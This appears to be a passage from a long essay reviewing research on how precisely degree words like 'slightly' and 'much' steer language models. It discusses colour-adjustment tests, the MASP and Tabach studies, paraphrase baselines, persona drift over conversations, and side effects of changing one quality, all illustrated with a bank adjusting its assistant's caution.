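
They measured the steps of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 12B on 32 colours, then compared four kinds of instruction on 128 new colours, with targets 6, 12 or 24 units away along one coordinate. The first gave only the direction. The second used a phrase chosen by a fixed rule: "a little" for corrections below 9 units, "somewhat" from 9 to 18, and "much" from 18 upwards. These cut-offs are similar to those Chang and colleagues chose for "slightly" and "much" when rewriting text. The third used a phrase selected from the measured steps. The fourth gave an exact number and told the model to leave the other coordinates alone. The table shows the average distance from the target after one revision.

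| Instruction | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 11.91 | 8.36 |
| Phrase chosen by fixed rule | 12.36 | 11.06 |
| Phrase chosen from measured steps | 6.86 | 5.89 |
| Exact number | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Given the distances to the targets, a model that ignored every instruction would have had an average error between 13 and 15. With the fixed rule, Qwen did only slightly better than that, even though about 99 per cent of its replies to graded instructions went in the requested direction. Adding a degree word by the fixed rule made no clear difference to Qwen's average error and increased Gemma's.

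The degree words evidently carried useful information in many cases, however, and a smaller number of very large overshoots made the average much worse. Gemma came within five units of the target 1,400 times out of 2,108 with the fixed rule, and only 924 times when the instruction gave no degree.

Choosing from measured steps mostly removed those overshoots. The number of moves that left the colour further from the target fell from 318 to 58 for Qwen and from 333 to 75 for Gemma. Nearly all the improvement came from targets 24 units away, where the average error fell by about 18 units for both models. There was no improvement at 12 units, and an improvement of less than one unit at 6. For most tasks, both the measured steps and the fixed rule led to the same phrase, and the same prompt produced the same colour, so the median difference between the methods was zero. Gemma came within five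 units of the target 1,398 times with the measured steps, almost exactly as often as with the fixed rule.

A fixed rule with better cut-offs might have closed part of the gap, but no single cut-off would suit every direction. In the pilot measurements, a correction of 24 units calls for "much" if the colour should be lighter but "somewhat" if it should be redder.

The best of three phrases can still produce a change of the wrong size. With the measured steps, Qwen's average error on the 24-unit targets was 15.3, because several directions had no phrase that produced a change close to 24. Extra phrases such as "quite a lot" might produce a change of that size, or might only duplicate "much". Loyola and colleagues didn't test any, but they did test repeated requests. On 200 targets, with up to five revisions each, Qwen finished an average of 3.0 units away when the program chose phrases from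 measured steps and 6.5 when it gave only directions. The direction-only instructions led to 152 harmful moves in 516 revisions, compared with 11 in 338 for the chosen phrases. This is encouraging for anyone who can adjust in small stages, but the program also knew exactly when to stop, and a person with only a rough idea of the colour they want would not.

Both models could usually make a change specified in exact numbers, so the large errors with phrases came from turning a word into an amount, not from an inability to handle the coordinates. This supports the view that operators should use numbers where they can. Numbers didn't always work, though. Gemma gave 27 unusable replies, all to instructions to make a colour greener by lowering $a$, and many of them left out a coordinate. Qwen missed the specified change by more than one unit 39 times, once by 51. The comparison also favours numbers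 because the exact instruction contained more information than any phrase and the colour, unlike an assistant's caution, was already in numerical form.

The bank could test its own phrases on old customer requests in the same way, but the results would apply to only the model it tested, since "a little more red" moved Gemma about 5 units and Qwen about 1. They also might not hold for another prompt. Loyola and colleagues tested two fairly small models with one wording of the task, at a temperature of zero. Larger models might have more even steps.

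### Whether weak words are harder

With colour, the strongest phrase caused most of the trouble, but research on how models interpret degree words suggests that the weak ones should be harder. *MASP*, a 2025 dataset by Gao, Ding and Liu, tests 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on over 80,000 questions in English and Chinese. Each question fixes a scale by stating, for instance, that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asks whether it follows that a plant of another height, such as 110 cm, is "very tall" or "slightly tall". The heights run from 60 to 140 cm, and the share of "yes" answers at each height shows how the model interprets the phrase.

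With "very", "really" and "extremely", the models behaved much like people, accepting the phrase only for taller plants. With "slightly", "somewhat" and "relatively", both models and people accepted shorter plants. People's agreement peaked at a middling height, such as 110 cm, and then fell, because a 140 cm plant is more than slightly tall, but the models' agreement kept rising with height. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models failed to capture how these words weaken an adjective.

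That conclusion is probably too strong, because people and models answered different questions. The human participants filled in the blanks in "A slightly tall plant is between __ cm and __ cm", so they had to name an upper limit. The models had to judge, for each height, whether one sentence entailed another. As Lorge and Pierrehumbert point out, something very cold is also at least somewhat cold. Listeners usually infer "and no more than that", but that isn't part of the literal meaning, and a speaker can cancel it ("slightly tall, in fact enormous"). A model that accepts a 140 cm plant as "slightly tall" may be applying the literal meaning, which is appropriate for a question about entailment.

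The correlations between human and model answers also differ between models. In English, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.70 for "slightly" and between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three boosters, and the gap was wider in Chinese. Mistral Small's correlation was higher for "slightly" than for "very" or "extremely". The published English figures for "somewhat" are identical to those for the plain adjective in all 11 models, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored. Models that scored better on general reasoning tests tended to give answers closer to people's.

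Gao and colleagues also fitted curves to the answers to find the height at which each phrase became acceptable. As the words got stronger, this threshold rose gradually for the models, while for people most of the rise came in one or two steps between neighbouring words. A model with evenly spaced steps would therefore be less like people, at least in this task. The order of the words is also disputed, since *MASP* ranks "somewhat" below "slightly" and Cliff's students put it above.

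The evidence on negation is weaker. According to the study's summary, models fail on negated forms, but according to its detailed results, five of them correctly separated "not very tall" from "very not tall". The researchers collected no human answers for these phrases and compared the models with curves predicted from theory. English speakers also wouldn't normally say "very not tall". An operator who writes "don't be very cautious" can't learn much from this about what the assistant will do.

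If models took "slightly" to mean "at least slightly", they should overshoot when asked for a slight change, since a big change would also satisfy the request. Qwen didn't do this with colours. Its median steps for "a little" were between 1 and 5 units, and it more often changed the colour too little. A step of 1.1 units, for example, covers little of the distance to a target 6 units redder. So the weakness found in *MASP* doesn't seem to carry over to this task.

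Weak words seem harder for models to tell apart in some tasks. When Tabach asked a model to reallocate working time, the four weakest of ten words all produced the same median allocation. If the bank's assistant treats caution in the same way, replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" will change nothing. For colour, a change in the right direction that falls short can never leave an error larger than the original gap, which is usually small when someone asks for a little. The error from overshooting has no such limit, and the strongest words produce the largest changes.

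## Whether a word keeps its strength when the starting point changes

A bank that has measured what "somewhat more cautious" does to its assistant will want the measurement to hold later, even if the assistant already confirms most payments by then. If degree words have stable strengths, the phrase should have much the same effect as before. If their strength depends on context, as it sometimes does when people interpret probability words, the effect could be much larger or vanish. Tabach's budget experiment is the most direct test so far, because it kept the words the same and changed the starting point.

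### Ten words without a starting point

In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 called a software tool to set the percentage of time architects spent on each of three tasks. In one condition, the prompt gave no current figure and said only that architects should spend, for instance, "slightly more time on innovation". The experiment included 6,620 runs across both conditions, both temperatures and a few checks with exact numbers.

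At a temperature of zero, the ten words produced five median allocations. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 per cent in every run. The stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70 per cent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70. "Moderately" gave 45, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model read it as an instruction to be moderate. The Spearman correlation with Tabach's ranking of the words was 0.845. The median financial result in the simulation was about $250,000 worse for "drastically" than for "moderately".

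Half of all working time is an odd reading of "slightly more", but the model was given no starting figure and had to pick a level. Tabach suggests that 50 per cent is a hedge, the least committal number available. It could also be what the model returns for any request to increase something. The study had no prompt that said only "more", so we can't tell whether the four weak words had a small effect or none. It also had no human comparison, so we don't know whether people would have distinguished between the four words.

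### When the model knows where it starts

In the other condition, the prompt stated the current allocation, at one of ten values from 0 to 89 per cent, and asked the model to change it, using phrases such as "slightly increase". Tabach then measured how much of the variation in the final allocations' ranks each factor explained alone. The result was 0.782 for the starting value and 0.079 for the word, and Tabach concludes that the starting value dominates.

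That comparison is limited evidence about whether a word keeps its strength. If a model added 1 point for the weakest word, 2 for the next and so on up to 10, whatever the starting value, each word would have a constant effect. The starting value would still account for about 99 per cent of the ordinary variance in the final allocations, because the starting values are much further apart than the additions.

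The gap between weak and strong words is better evidence, because a model that added fixed amounts would keep the gap constant. The table shows the approximate observed gap in percentage points. The last two columns show the gaps two simple rules would predict, given the 40-point gap at zero.

| Starting allocation | Observed gap | Each word adds a fixed amount | Each word uses a fixed share of the remaining room |
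|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| 50% | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| 75% | 0 | 25 at most | 10 |

The gap between the words shrank much faster than the time left to reassign. Some shrinkage is sensible, since a planner with little time left to reassign should make smaller changes. But at a start of 75 per cent, all ten words gave a median of 80, although "slightly" could have added 2 points and "drastically" 15.

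A multiplicative reading also predicts that the starting point will matter, but not in this way. If each word multiplied the current allocation, the gap would grow as the start rose, and no word could move an allocation of zero. A more charitable version of Cliff's rule lets the situation set a standard change $s(b)$ for each starting value $b$, which the word then multiplies by its own factor $c_w$:

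$$\text{change} = c_w\, s(b).$$

If words keep their strength, the ratio between two words' changes must stay the same, however quickly the standard change shrinks towards the ceiling. By Cliff's multipliers, "extremely" should always produce 2.7 times as much change as "slightly". At 75 per cent, every word in Tabach's study produced the same 5-point change, so every ratio was 1. Using log-odds or some other unit wouldn't alter that, because equal outputs stay equal in any unit.

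The choice of word had a much larger effect at low starting values. For starts up to 25 per cent, the word explained 65.3 per cent of the variation by rank and the starting value explained 12.5 per cent. For starts from 32 to 75 per cent, the word explained 6.5 per cent and the starting value 88.0 per cent. Tabach chose where to split the data after seeing the results, but the change is too large for that to matter much. The result may also reflect a bias towards round numbers, which is harder to dismiss. Tabach noticed that round starting values tended to produce round answers, so a start of 75 may have led to 80 whichever word was used. Starts of 73 or 77 might have separated the words a little.

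### Near the limit

When the starting value was 89 per cent, the model sometimes made no change. The five weaker words, from "slightly" to "moderately", produced a small increase in all 30 runs. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never produced a tool call, and "dramatically" did so in only one run. When the model made no tool call, it replied in text, usually pointing out that the three allocations had to add up to 100. "Drastically" produced an increase in 28 of 30 runs, to a median of 91.2 per cent.

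"Considerably" moved the allocation less than "slightly" did, which breaks the monotonic order the bank wanted. Each response is defensible by itself. A considerable increase from 89 per cent is arguably impossible, and an employee given that request might well ask a question first. "Drastically" may have worked as "as much as you can", which a model can always attempt. But an operator would struggle to predict these responses. "Drastically" and "dramatically" are near-synonyms that gave the same allocation when there was no starting figure, yet here one usually produced a change and the other almost never did. If software passes the request along and reads only the tool call, nobody sees the model's explanation.

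The rise from 89 to 91.2 per cent was only a fifth of the 11 points available below 100, the same share that "slightly" produced from a starting point of 75 per cent. Tabach nevertheless describes 91.2 per cent as close to the local ceiling.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, give two reasons why a prompt may have little effect. The model's default may already be near the end of the scale, or the model may have room to move but barely change. They gave models lists of principles to follow, such as keeping organised, and found both problems. Their index measures how much closer a prompt brings the model to the extreme, as a share of the whole scale, so a model that starts at 0.9 out of 1 can gain at most 0.1. Dividing the change by the room left would be a better way to compare words across starting points. By that measure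 too, the identical answers at 75 per cent are not a ceiling effect.

A model's default is also a poor guide to whether it will respond equally to pushes in opposite directions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tested such pushes on dilemmas about whom to save. Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning, showed no clear preference between men and women by default. Telling the model that it identified as male changed nothing, but telling it that it identified as female made it favour saving women 99 per cent of the time. Across models, the strength of the default preference had no clear correlation with how unequal the responses to the two pushes were. A bank therefore can't infer from a moderate level of caution that "more" and "less" will work equally well, and Tabach tested only increases.

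### Harmless rewording as a yardstick

Tabach's repeated runs all used one sentence pattern per condition. At a temperature of zero, most of those runs are near-copies, so they show that the sentence gives a steady result but not that another sentence with the same word would give the same result. The two conditions differed in wording as well as in whether they stated a starting value.

A degree word controls behaviour only if changing it has a larger effect than rewording that keeps the meaning the same. Suppose "somewhat" raises the assistant's confirmations from 10 to 14 per hundred payments. That rise is much weaker evidence of control if writing "clients" instead of "customers" moves the figure anywhere between 9 and 15.

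Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, turned this idea into a statistical test. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time, so the first figure is almost no evidence of an effect of gender. Their method compares each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, because the amount of rewording affects the result. In one task, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as they reworded more of the prompt. Swapping "slightly" for "somewhat" changes one word, so it needs to be compared with an equally small edit.

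An edit's effect should be compared with the effect of paraphrasing the prompt, as well as with the variation between repeated runs. Yang and colleagues applied this test to an earlier study of edited patient descriptions, using two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had more effect than random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when the edit was compared with paraphrases. In their main analysis, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all from the smaller model and one type of edit, which added exclamations and words such as "really" and "very". This is weak evidence that boosters have an effect beyond that of rewording, although these were in the patient's description and not in an instruction. The test is also strict, because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the edit's effect harder to detect.

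How much noise to expect depends on the model and the task. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose after harmless changes to standard test questions. Averaged over six tests, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos and spacing errors lowered it by 6.5 and 9.3 points. Edits of all types accounted for roughly half of the variation in whether most open models got a question right, and more than a quarter for commercial models. With one run per question, those shares include some random variation. The paraphrase figures are fairly reassuring, but a test question has a right answer, which helps keep the model's response stable. The effect of an instruction like "somewhat more cautious" may depend more on the surrounding words, because it has no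 right answer.

When there is no right answer, a model's behaviour can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave models files and tools but little or no direction, and recorded what they did. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs. The figure was 0 per cent under one rewording of the prompt and 100 per cent under another. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but chance can't plausibly explain a range that wide.

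Graded instructions have had more consistent effects in the few studies that reworded them. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested three wordings of an instruction at each of five levels, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, on a bargaining task and a sales task. Rewording changed the average effect of moving up the levels by no more than 20 per cent, and results differed far more between tasks than between wordings. However, the levels differed in content as well as degree, which makes them easier to tell apart than "slightly" and "somewhat".

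Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (*Stable Personas*, 2026) came closer to testing degree words. They told seven models to play adults with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and to describe a working day. Three of the seven models then rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 36, without seeing the original instructions. On a sample of the descriptions, five psychologists agreed closely with those ratings. One version of the prompt set the symptom level mainly with frequency words such as "rarely", "sometimes" and "frequently". A second reworded and reordered the same content, and a third gave the level as ratings out of 7.

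| Version of the prompt | Low | Moderate | High | Gap between moderate and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency words | 0.9 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 2.3 |
| Frequency words, reworded | 0.0 | 15.9 | 19.4 | 3.5 |
| Ratings out of 7 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.7 | 7.3 |

The level explained 89.5 per cent of the variance and the version of the prompt 0.6 per cent, but most of the level's effect comes from the low level, whose prompts largely said that the person did not have the symptoms. Between moderate and high, the frequency words made a difference of 2.3 or 3.5 points. That is larger, though not comfortably, than the 1.7 points by which rewording moved the moderate score. Switching to ratings out of 7 moved that score by as much as 4.2 points.

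By the same standard, the 40-point gap between Tabach's weak and strong words at low starting values would probably remain if the sentence changed, but the 5-point differences between some neighbouring words might not.

### Whether the effect lasts through a conversation

The starting point also changes during a conversation, as the model's own replies accumulate after the instruction. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran a second experiment with conversations of 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, the average rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high level and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The high level stayed about 1.3 times the moderate one, while the gap between them narrowed from 4.3 points to 3.2. At the high level, the rating fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 but by under 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' ratings of their own symptoms hardly changed, so someone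 who relied on a model's self-ratings would miss the decline.

Part of this fade may occur because conversations move away from topics where the symptoms would show. In a later study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), the high level fell by 4.0 points in unscripted conversations and only 0.1 in scripted ones. An assistant that handles only payment queries may therefore keep its instructed level better than one that chats about anything.

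Studies of other instructions mostly report the same downward drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) followed seven models for more than 100 rounds and found that they drifted back towards their behaviour without a persona, more so when the user had a task to complete. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single yes-or-no requirement at the start of a 50-turn conversation. Their accuracy in following it fell by 26 per cent on average, though the best model lost 12 per cent at most. *Drift No More?* (2025) disputes that the decay is endless and models the drift as random movement within limits. The ratings in *Stable Personas* fit that account, since they fell more slowly in the second half of the conversation than in the first, but three measurements can't show where the fall would stop.

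Repeating an instruction helps it keep its strength over a conversation. In an experiment for *DIAL* (2026), a paper on a new steering method, Gemma 2 9B had to work a given concept into its replies. When only the user's first message included the request, the model's score out of 2 fell from 1.44 on the first turn to 0.64 on the second and 0.20 on the tenth, barely above the 0.16 it got with no instruction. When every message repeated the request, the score on the tenth turn was 1.27. A bank's standing instructions sit in a separate part of the prompt and may fade less quickly.

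In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared types of reminder for personas with moderate and high levels of ADHD symptoms. They used 28-turn conversations and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Repeating the whole description cut the rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22 to 27 per cent. In the best method, a second model compared the latest ratings with those from the start of the conversation and wrote a short correction naming the behaviours that had become too weak or too strong. This cut the rate by 87 per cent, but no method removed the drift completely.

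All these reminders restated a fixed description, such as a person who is "sometimes" distracted, but "Be somewhat more cautious" describes a change. If the model compares each reply with its previous one, repeating that instruction every turn could raise its caution step by step to a maximum. The bank could avoid that risk by describing the level of caution it wants instead of a change.

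## Whether one quality can be changed by degrees without changing others

Experiments that measured several qualities at once have mostly found that changing one also changes others. Even if the bank gets the amount of caution it asked for every time, it may be unhappy if the assistant's replies have also become longer, colder or less useful. Cliff's rule, by contrast, gives each adjective its own scale, so a multiplier on "formal" should not affect how long or difficult a text is. Anyone who wants to replace words with a panel of sliders, one for each quality, makes the same assumption.

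### Splitting an error into two parts

Chang and colleagues treat a text as a point in space, with one axis for each quality. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the point the requester wants and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. The request is then an arrow, $r = z^* - z_0$, and so is the change the model made, $m = \hat z - z_0$. The steering error is the distance left between the rewrite and the target:

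$$\lVert z^* - \hat z\rVert = \lVert r - m\rVert.$$

This distance alone doesn't tell the requester whether the model moved by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two arrows, the model moved $\lVert m\rVert\cos\theta$ along the line of the request and $\lVert m\rVert\sin\theta$ at right angles to it. The request has no sideways part, so all of the sideways movement is error, and by Pythagoras

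$$\lVert r-m\rVert^2 = \big(\lVert r\rVert - \lVert m\rVert\cos\theta\big)^2 + \big(\lVert m\rVert\sin\theta\big)^2.$$

To get the step error, Chang and colleagues divide the part along the request by the size of the request. To get the side-effect score, they divide the sideways part by the size of the change the model made:

$$\text{step error} = \frac{\big|\,\lVert r\rVert - \lVert m\rVert\cos\theta\,\big|}{\lVert r\rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert m\rVert\sin\theta}{\lVert m\rVert} = \sin\theta.$$

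The side-effect score therefore depends only on direction. It is 0 if the model moves along the line of the request and 1 if it moves at right angles to it.

For example, suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The requester wants difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, so the target is (0.7, 0.4). The model's rewrite scores (0.6, 0.8). Difficulty has risen by 0.3 and formality by 0.4, a total distance of 0.5. The step error is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the rise in difficulty is a quarter less than requested. The side-effect score is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.4^2}$, about 0.41. Someone who checked only reading difficulty would think the model had done quite well, although it changed formality more than difficulty.

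A model can lower its side-effect score by returning the text unchanged, which causes no side effects but gives a step error of 1. When a request names several qualities, the score also counts errors in their proportions. If the requester wants equal rises in difficulty and formality, and the model delivers only the rise in difficulty, its change is 45 degrees off the requested direction and it scores 0.71, even though it changed only a quality that the request named.

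### Rewriting texts by "slightly" and "much"

In the main experiment, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television plot summaries, and made 32 requests about each. They used formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and each request asked for changes in three of these four qualities. They defined "slightly harder to read" as a rise of up to about two American school grades, "much harder" as a rise of more than about five, and "much longer" as at least 700 extra words. In the prompts used to compare models, they also told the models not to change anything else, even if the result sounded unnatural.

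Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change, with a median step error of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects were barely smaller in larger models. The best median side-effect score on a single attempt was Llama 3.3's 0.718, which corresponds to a change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Each request named three of the four qualities, so some of that error must come from changing those three in the wrong proportions rather than from changing the fourth. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern was the same in the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

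When a request mentioned only reading difficulty, Llama 3.3 tended to make the text more formal as well. This helps if the user also wants more formal text and hurts if they want it less formal. The rewrite in the example above would have exactly met a request for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.4 more formality, but would have missed a request for 0.3 more difficulty and 0.3 less formality by 0.7. Consistent with this, Llama 3.3's median steering error was 0.404 when the two qualities were supposed to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they were supposed to move in opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal".

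### Prompts, repeated attempts and training

Better prompts mainly reduced the step error. When Chang and colleagues removed the instruction to change nothing else and added specific advice, such as combining short sentences, the small Llama model's median step error fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The model's side effects stayed high under every prompt they tried.

Best-of-N sampling worked better. The model writes N versions and a program keeps the one closest to the target. With four attempts, the small Llama had a steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt, and a side-effect score of 0.673. So the model can produce better-targeted rewrites but rarely does on the first attempt. Each further doubling, up to 128 attempts, cut the steering error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a program that can score every draft, which is easy for word counts and much harder for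 caution.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many rewrites and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. They simplified the task to two qualities, reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for a change in only one. This makes the side-effect score easier to interpret, because it reflects only changes in the other quality. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests, so the figures aren't comparable with the medians above.

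| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Step error | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce step error only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error clearly taught the model to make changes of about the right size. It did little to reduce side effects, for which the trained model scored 0.160 and the untrained model 0.147. (Chang and colleagues' text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but in their table that figure belongs to best-of-128.) The untrained model's score is lower than it should be because the model returned 13.2 per cent of the texts word for word. If those copies counted as zero, its average for the texts it did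 change was about 0.17, close to the trained model's score. Training on only one part of the error made the other part worse. The model trained only to avoid side effects had a larger step error than if it had left every text unchanged.

The training reduced side effects only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317, for requests to move the two qualities apart. For the easier requests, to move them together, side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The gap between the two kinds of request shrank from 0.114 to 0.005 mostly because of that rise, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the training separated the qualities.

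Individual rewrites show more clearly what the model learned. Asked to make one text more formal but easier to read, the untrained model used longer words and kept the long sentences, which made the text harder to read. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model turned "thrust into the limelight" into "totally getting roasted" and added so much filler that the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The reading-difficulty formula, which uses only sentence and word length, scored the new version almost three school grades harder, though most readers probably wouldn't. Some of the side effects in this study may therefore be changes in the formulas' scores that a reader would never notice. The small Llama's judgements of which of two texts was more formal, or harder to read, matched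 the formulas' results only about 73 per cent of the time.

### Setting two levels in one prompt

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked how well a model can control one quality when the prompt also sets another. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. The prompts gave levels as numbers, from 0/4 for none to 4/4 for as much as possible, so the study didn't test degree words. Three open models with 11 to 14 billion parameters wrote arguments, continued stories and turned small sets of data into prose. GPT-4.1 then ranked the five versions of each text by comparing them in pairs, and Labroo and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the requested order.

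The table gives the average correlations for stories. "Alone" means that the prompt set only that quality, and "with partner" means that it also held the other quality in the pair at a fixed level.

| Quality | Llama 3.2 11B, alone | Llama, with partner | Qwen3 14B, alone | Qwen, with partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
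| Clarity | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Politeness | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Formality | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Assertiveness | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Qwen kept most of its control, while Llama lost a lot of it. Serapio-García and colleagues saw a similar split when their prompts set five personality traits at once. Labroo and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the biggest current models may lose even less control than Qwen did. The correlations also don't measure the size of the steps, so Qwen's five levels of humour could have moved much closer together.

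Much of Llama's loss probably came from having to follow a second instruction at all, rather than from entanglement, in which changing one quality also changes another, because the partner quality's requested level was the same in all five versions. Labroo and colleagues also ran a version in which the partner's level varied at random, which gives entanglement more chance to disturb the order. For Llama's formality in the data task, the correlation was 0.80 when formality was requested alone, 0.42 with assertiveness fixed and 0.22 with assertiveness varying. Qwen's figures were 0.96, 0.88 and 0.86. Both the second instruction and entanglement seem to affect Llama, while Qwen seems slightly affected by the second instruction and hardly at all by entanglement.

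Clarity was the hardest quality to control, even when the prompt set no other quality. When Llama wrote arguments at five levels of clarity, the average correlation was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Shuffling five texts at random would give an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the requested level made no detectable difference to the order. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.92 for clarity in stories, but only 0.15 in the data task, and −0.25 there when the prompt also set politeness, which means that asking for more clarity tended to produce less. These models may write so clearly by default that they have little room to improve, and they may be unable to write unclearly on purpose. The judge could also have ranked the texts incorrectly. Labroo and colleagues checked it with three people, who looked at six rankings each and gave it 14 points out of 18.

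### Whether entanglement is a fault

Hard texts tend to be formal. A person making a letter harder to read would probably make it more formal too, and someone who asks for a harder letter without mentioning formality may expect that. Chang and colleagues' standard, that every quality the request leaves out should stay exactly the same, is stricter than ordinary usage. A fair test would give the same requests to human editors and measure how much their rewrites change other qualities. This defence of models that change both qualities is weaker when the instruction names both or forbids other changes. Someone who asks for text that is harder to read but less formal has ruled out the usual combination.

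Chang and colleagues tried to find out whether the links between qualities came from the texts or from the model. They compared correlations between qualities in the source texts with those in the part of the small Llama's rewrites that neither the source text nor the instruction could explain. Many of the correlations changed sign, which suggests that the model adds links of its own. This evidence is weak because the analysis may have removed the effect it was meant to detect. If a request for difficulty reliably makes the text more formal, the instruction explains that change, so the analysis would exclude it.

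Effects that run in only one direction are harder to explain by how qualities go together in human writing, because if two qualities tended to occur together, raising either one should raise the other. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to show one of twelve qualities and had one of the three, Qwen3 8B, compare each reply with a neutral one. Qwen3 8B judged replies to "be expert" more efficient than the neutral reply 66 per cent of the time, but judged replies to "be efficient" more expert only 35 per cent of the time. This particular asymmetry still makes sense in human terms, since experts tend to get to the point but people who get to the point aren't necessarily experts.

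The best evidence that training creates some of these links is that banning commas can make a model's answers less thorough, a link that hardly anyone would defend. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) told models to answer ordinary questions without using a comma, or without some other common word or punctuation mark. These rules lowered seven instruction-tuned models' ratings for comprehensiveness by between 14 and 48 per cent. On a sample of questions, the restricted replies kept only half of the factual claims in the unrestricted ones. Base models, which lack that tuning, showed no consistent loss under the same rules. The tuned models could still write thorough prose without commas. When Llama 3.1 8B first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to fit the rule, it kept 96 per cent of the length, compared with 49 per cent when it had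 to follow the rule while answering.

### What may change along with caution

"More cautious" is less specific than "more formal", so it's harder to say what counts as a side effect. Extra caveats are arguably part of what the bank asked for, but shorter explanations and a colder tone are not. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested four realistic instructions, including one to hedge for legal compliance, and found that they reduced comprehensiveness by 22 to 34 per cent. Trying to be helpful can also make models less cautious. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), models giving practical advice left out almost all their usual warnings about cause and effect until they were prompted to correct themselves. A bank that later tells its assistant to be "much more helpful" could undo some of the caution it had added.

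Length is probably the first thing to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on 67. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a side effect. A single pattern, running from elaborate replies to terse ones, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in these effects. Length explained at most 19 per cent, so the pattern involved more than word count. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. If prompts work in the same way, a bank that asks a model to disclose more uncertainty may get less thorough answers.

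Length also makes side effects hard to trace. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model on short answers with little hedging had unintended effects. A comparison that matched the answers for length did not establish whether the brevity or the style caused them.

Ong and colleagues' results mostly support the idea that a small change in caution would have small side effects, because the side effects grew roughly in line with the strength of the steering. Prompts may have less gradual effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, a ban on commas reduced comprehensiveness by 27 per cent, and a ban on both commas and colons reduced it by only 30 per cent. The model seems to have switched to a shorter kind of answer when given any such rule. If a bank's instruction to be "slightly more cautious" sets off a similar switch, softening the wording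 will not restore the missing detail.

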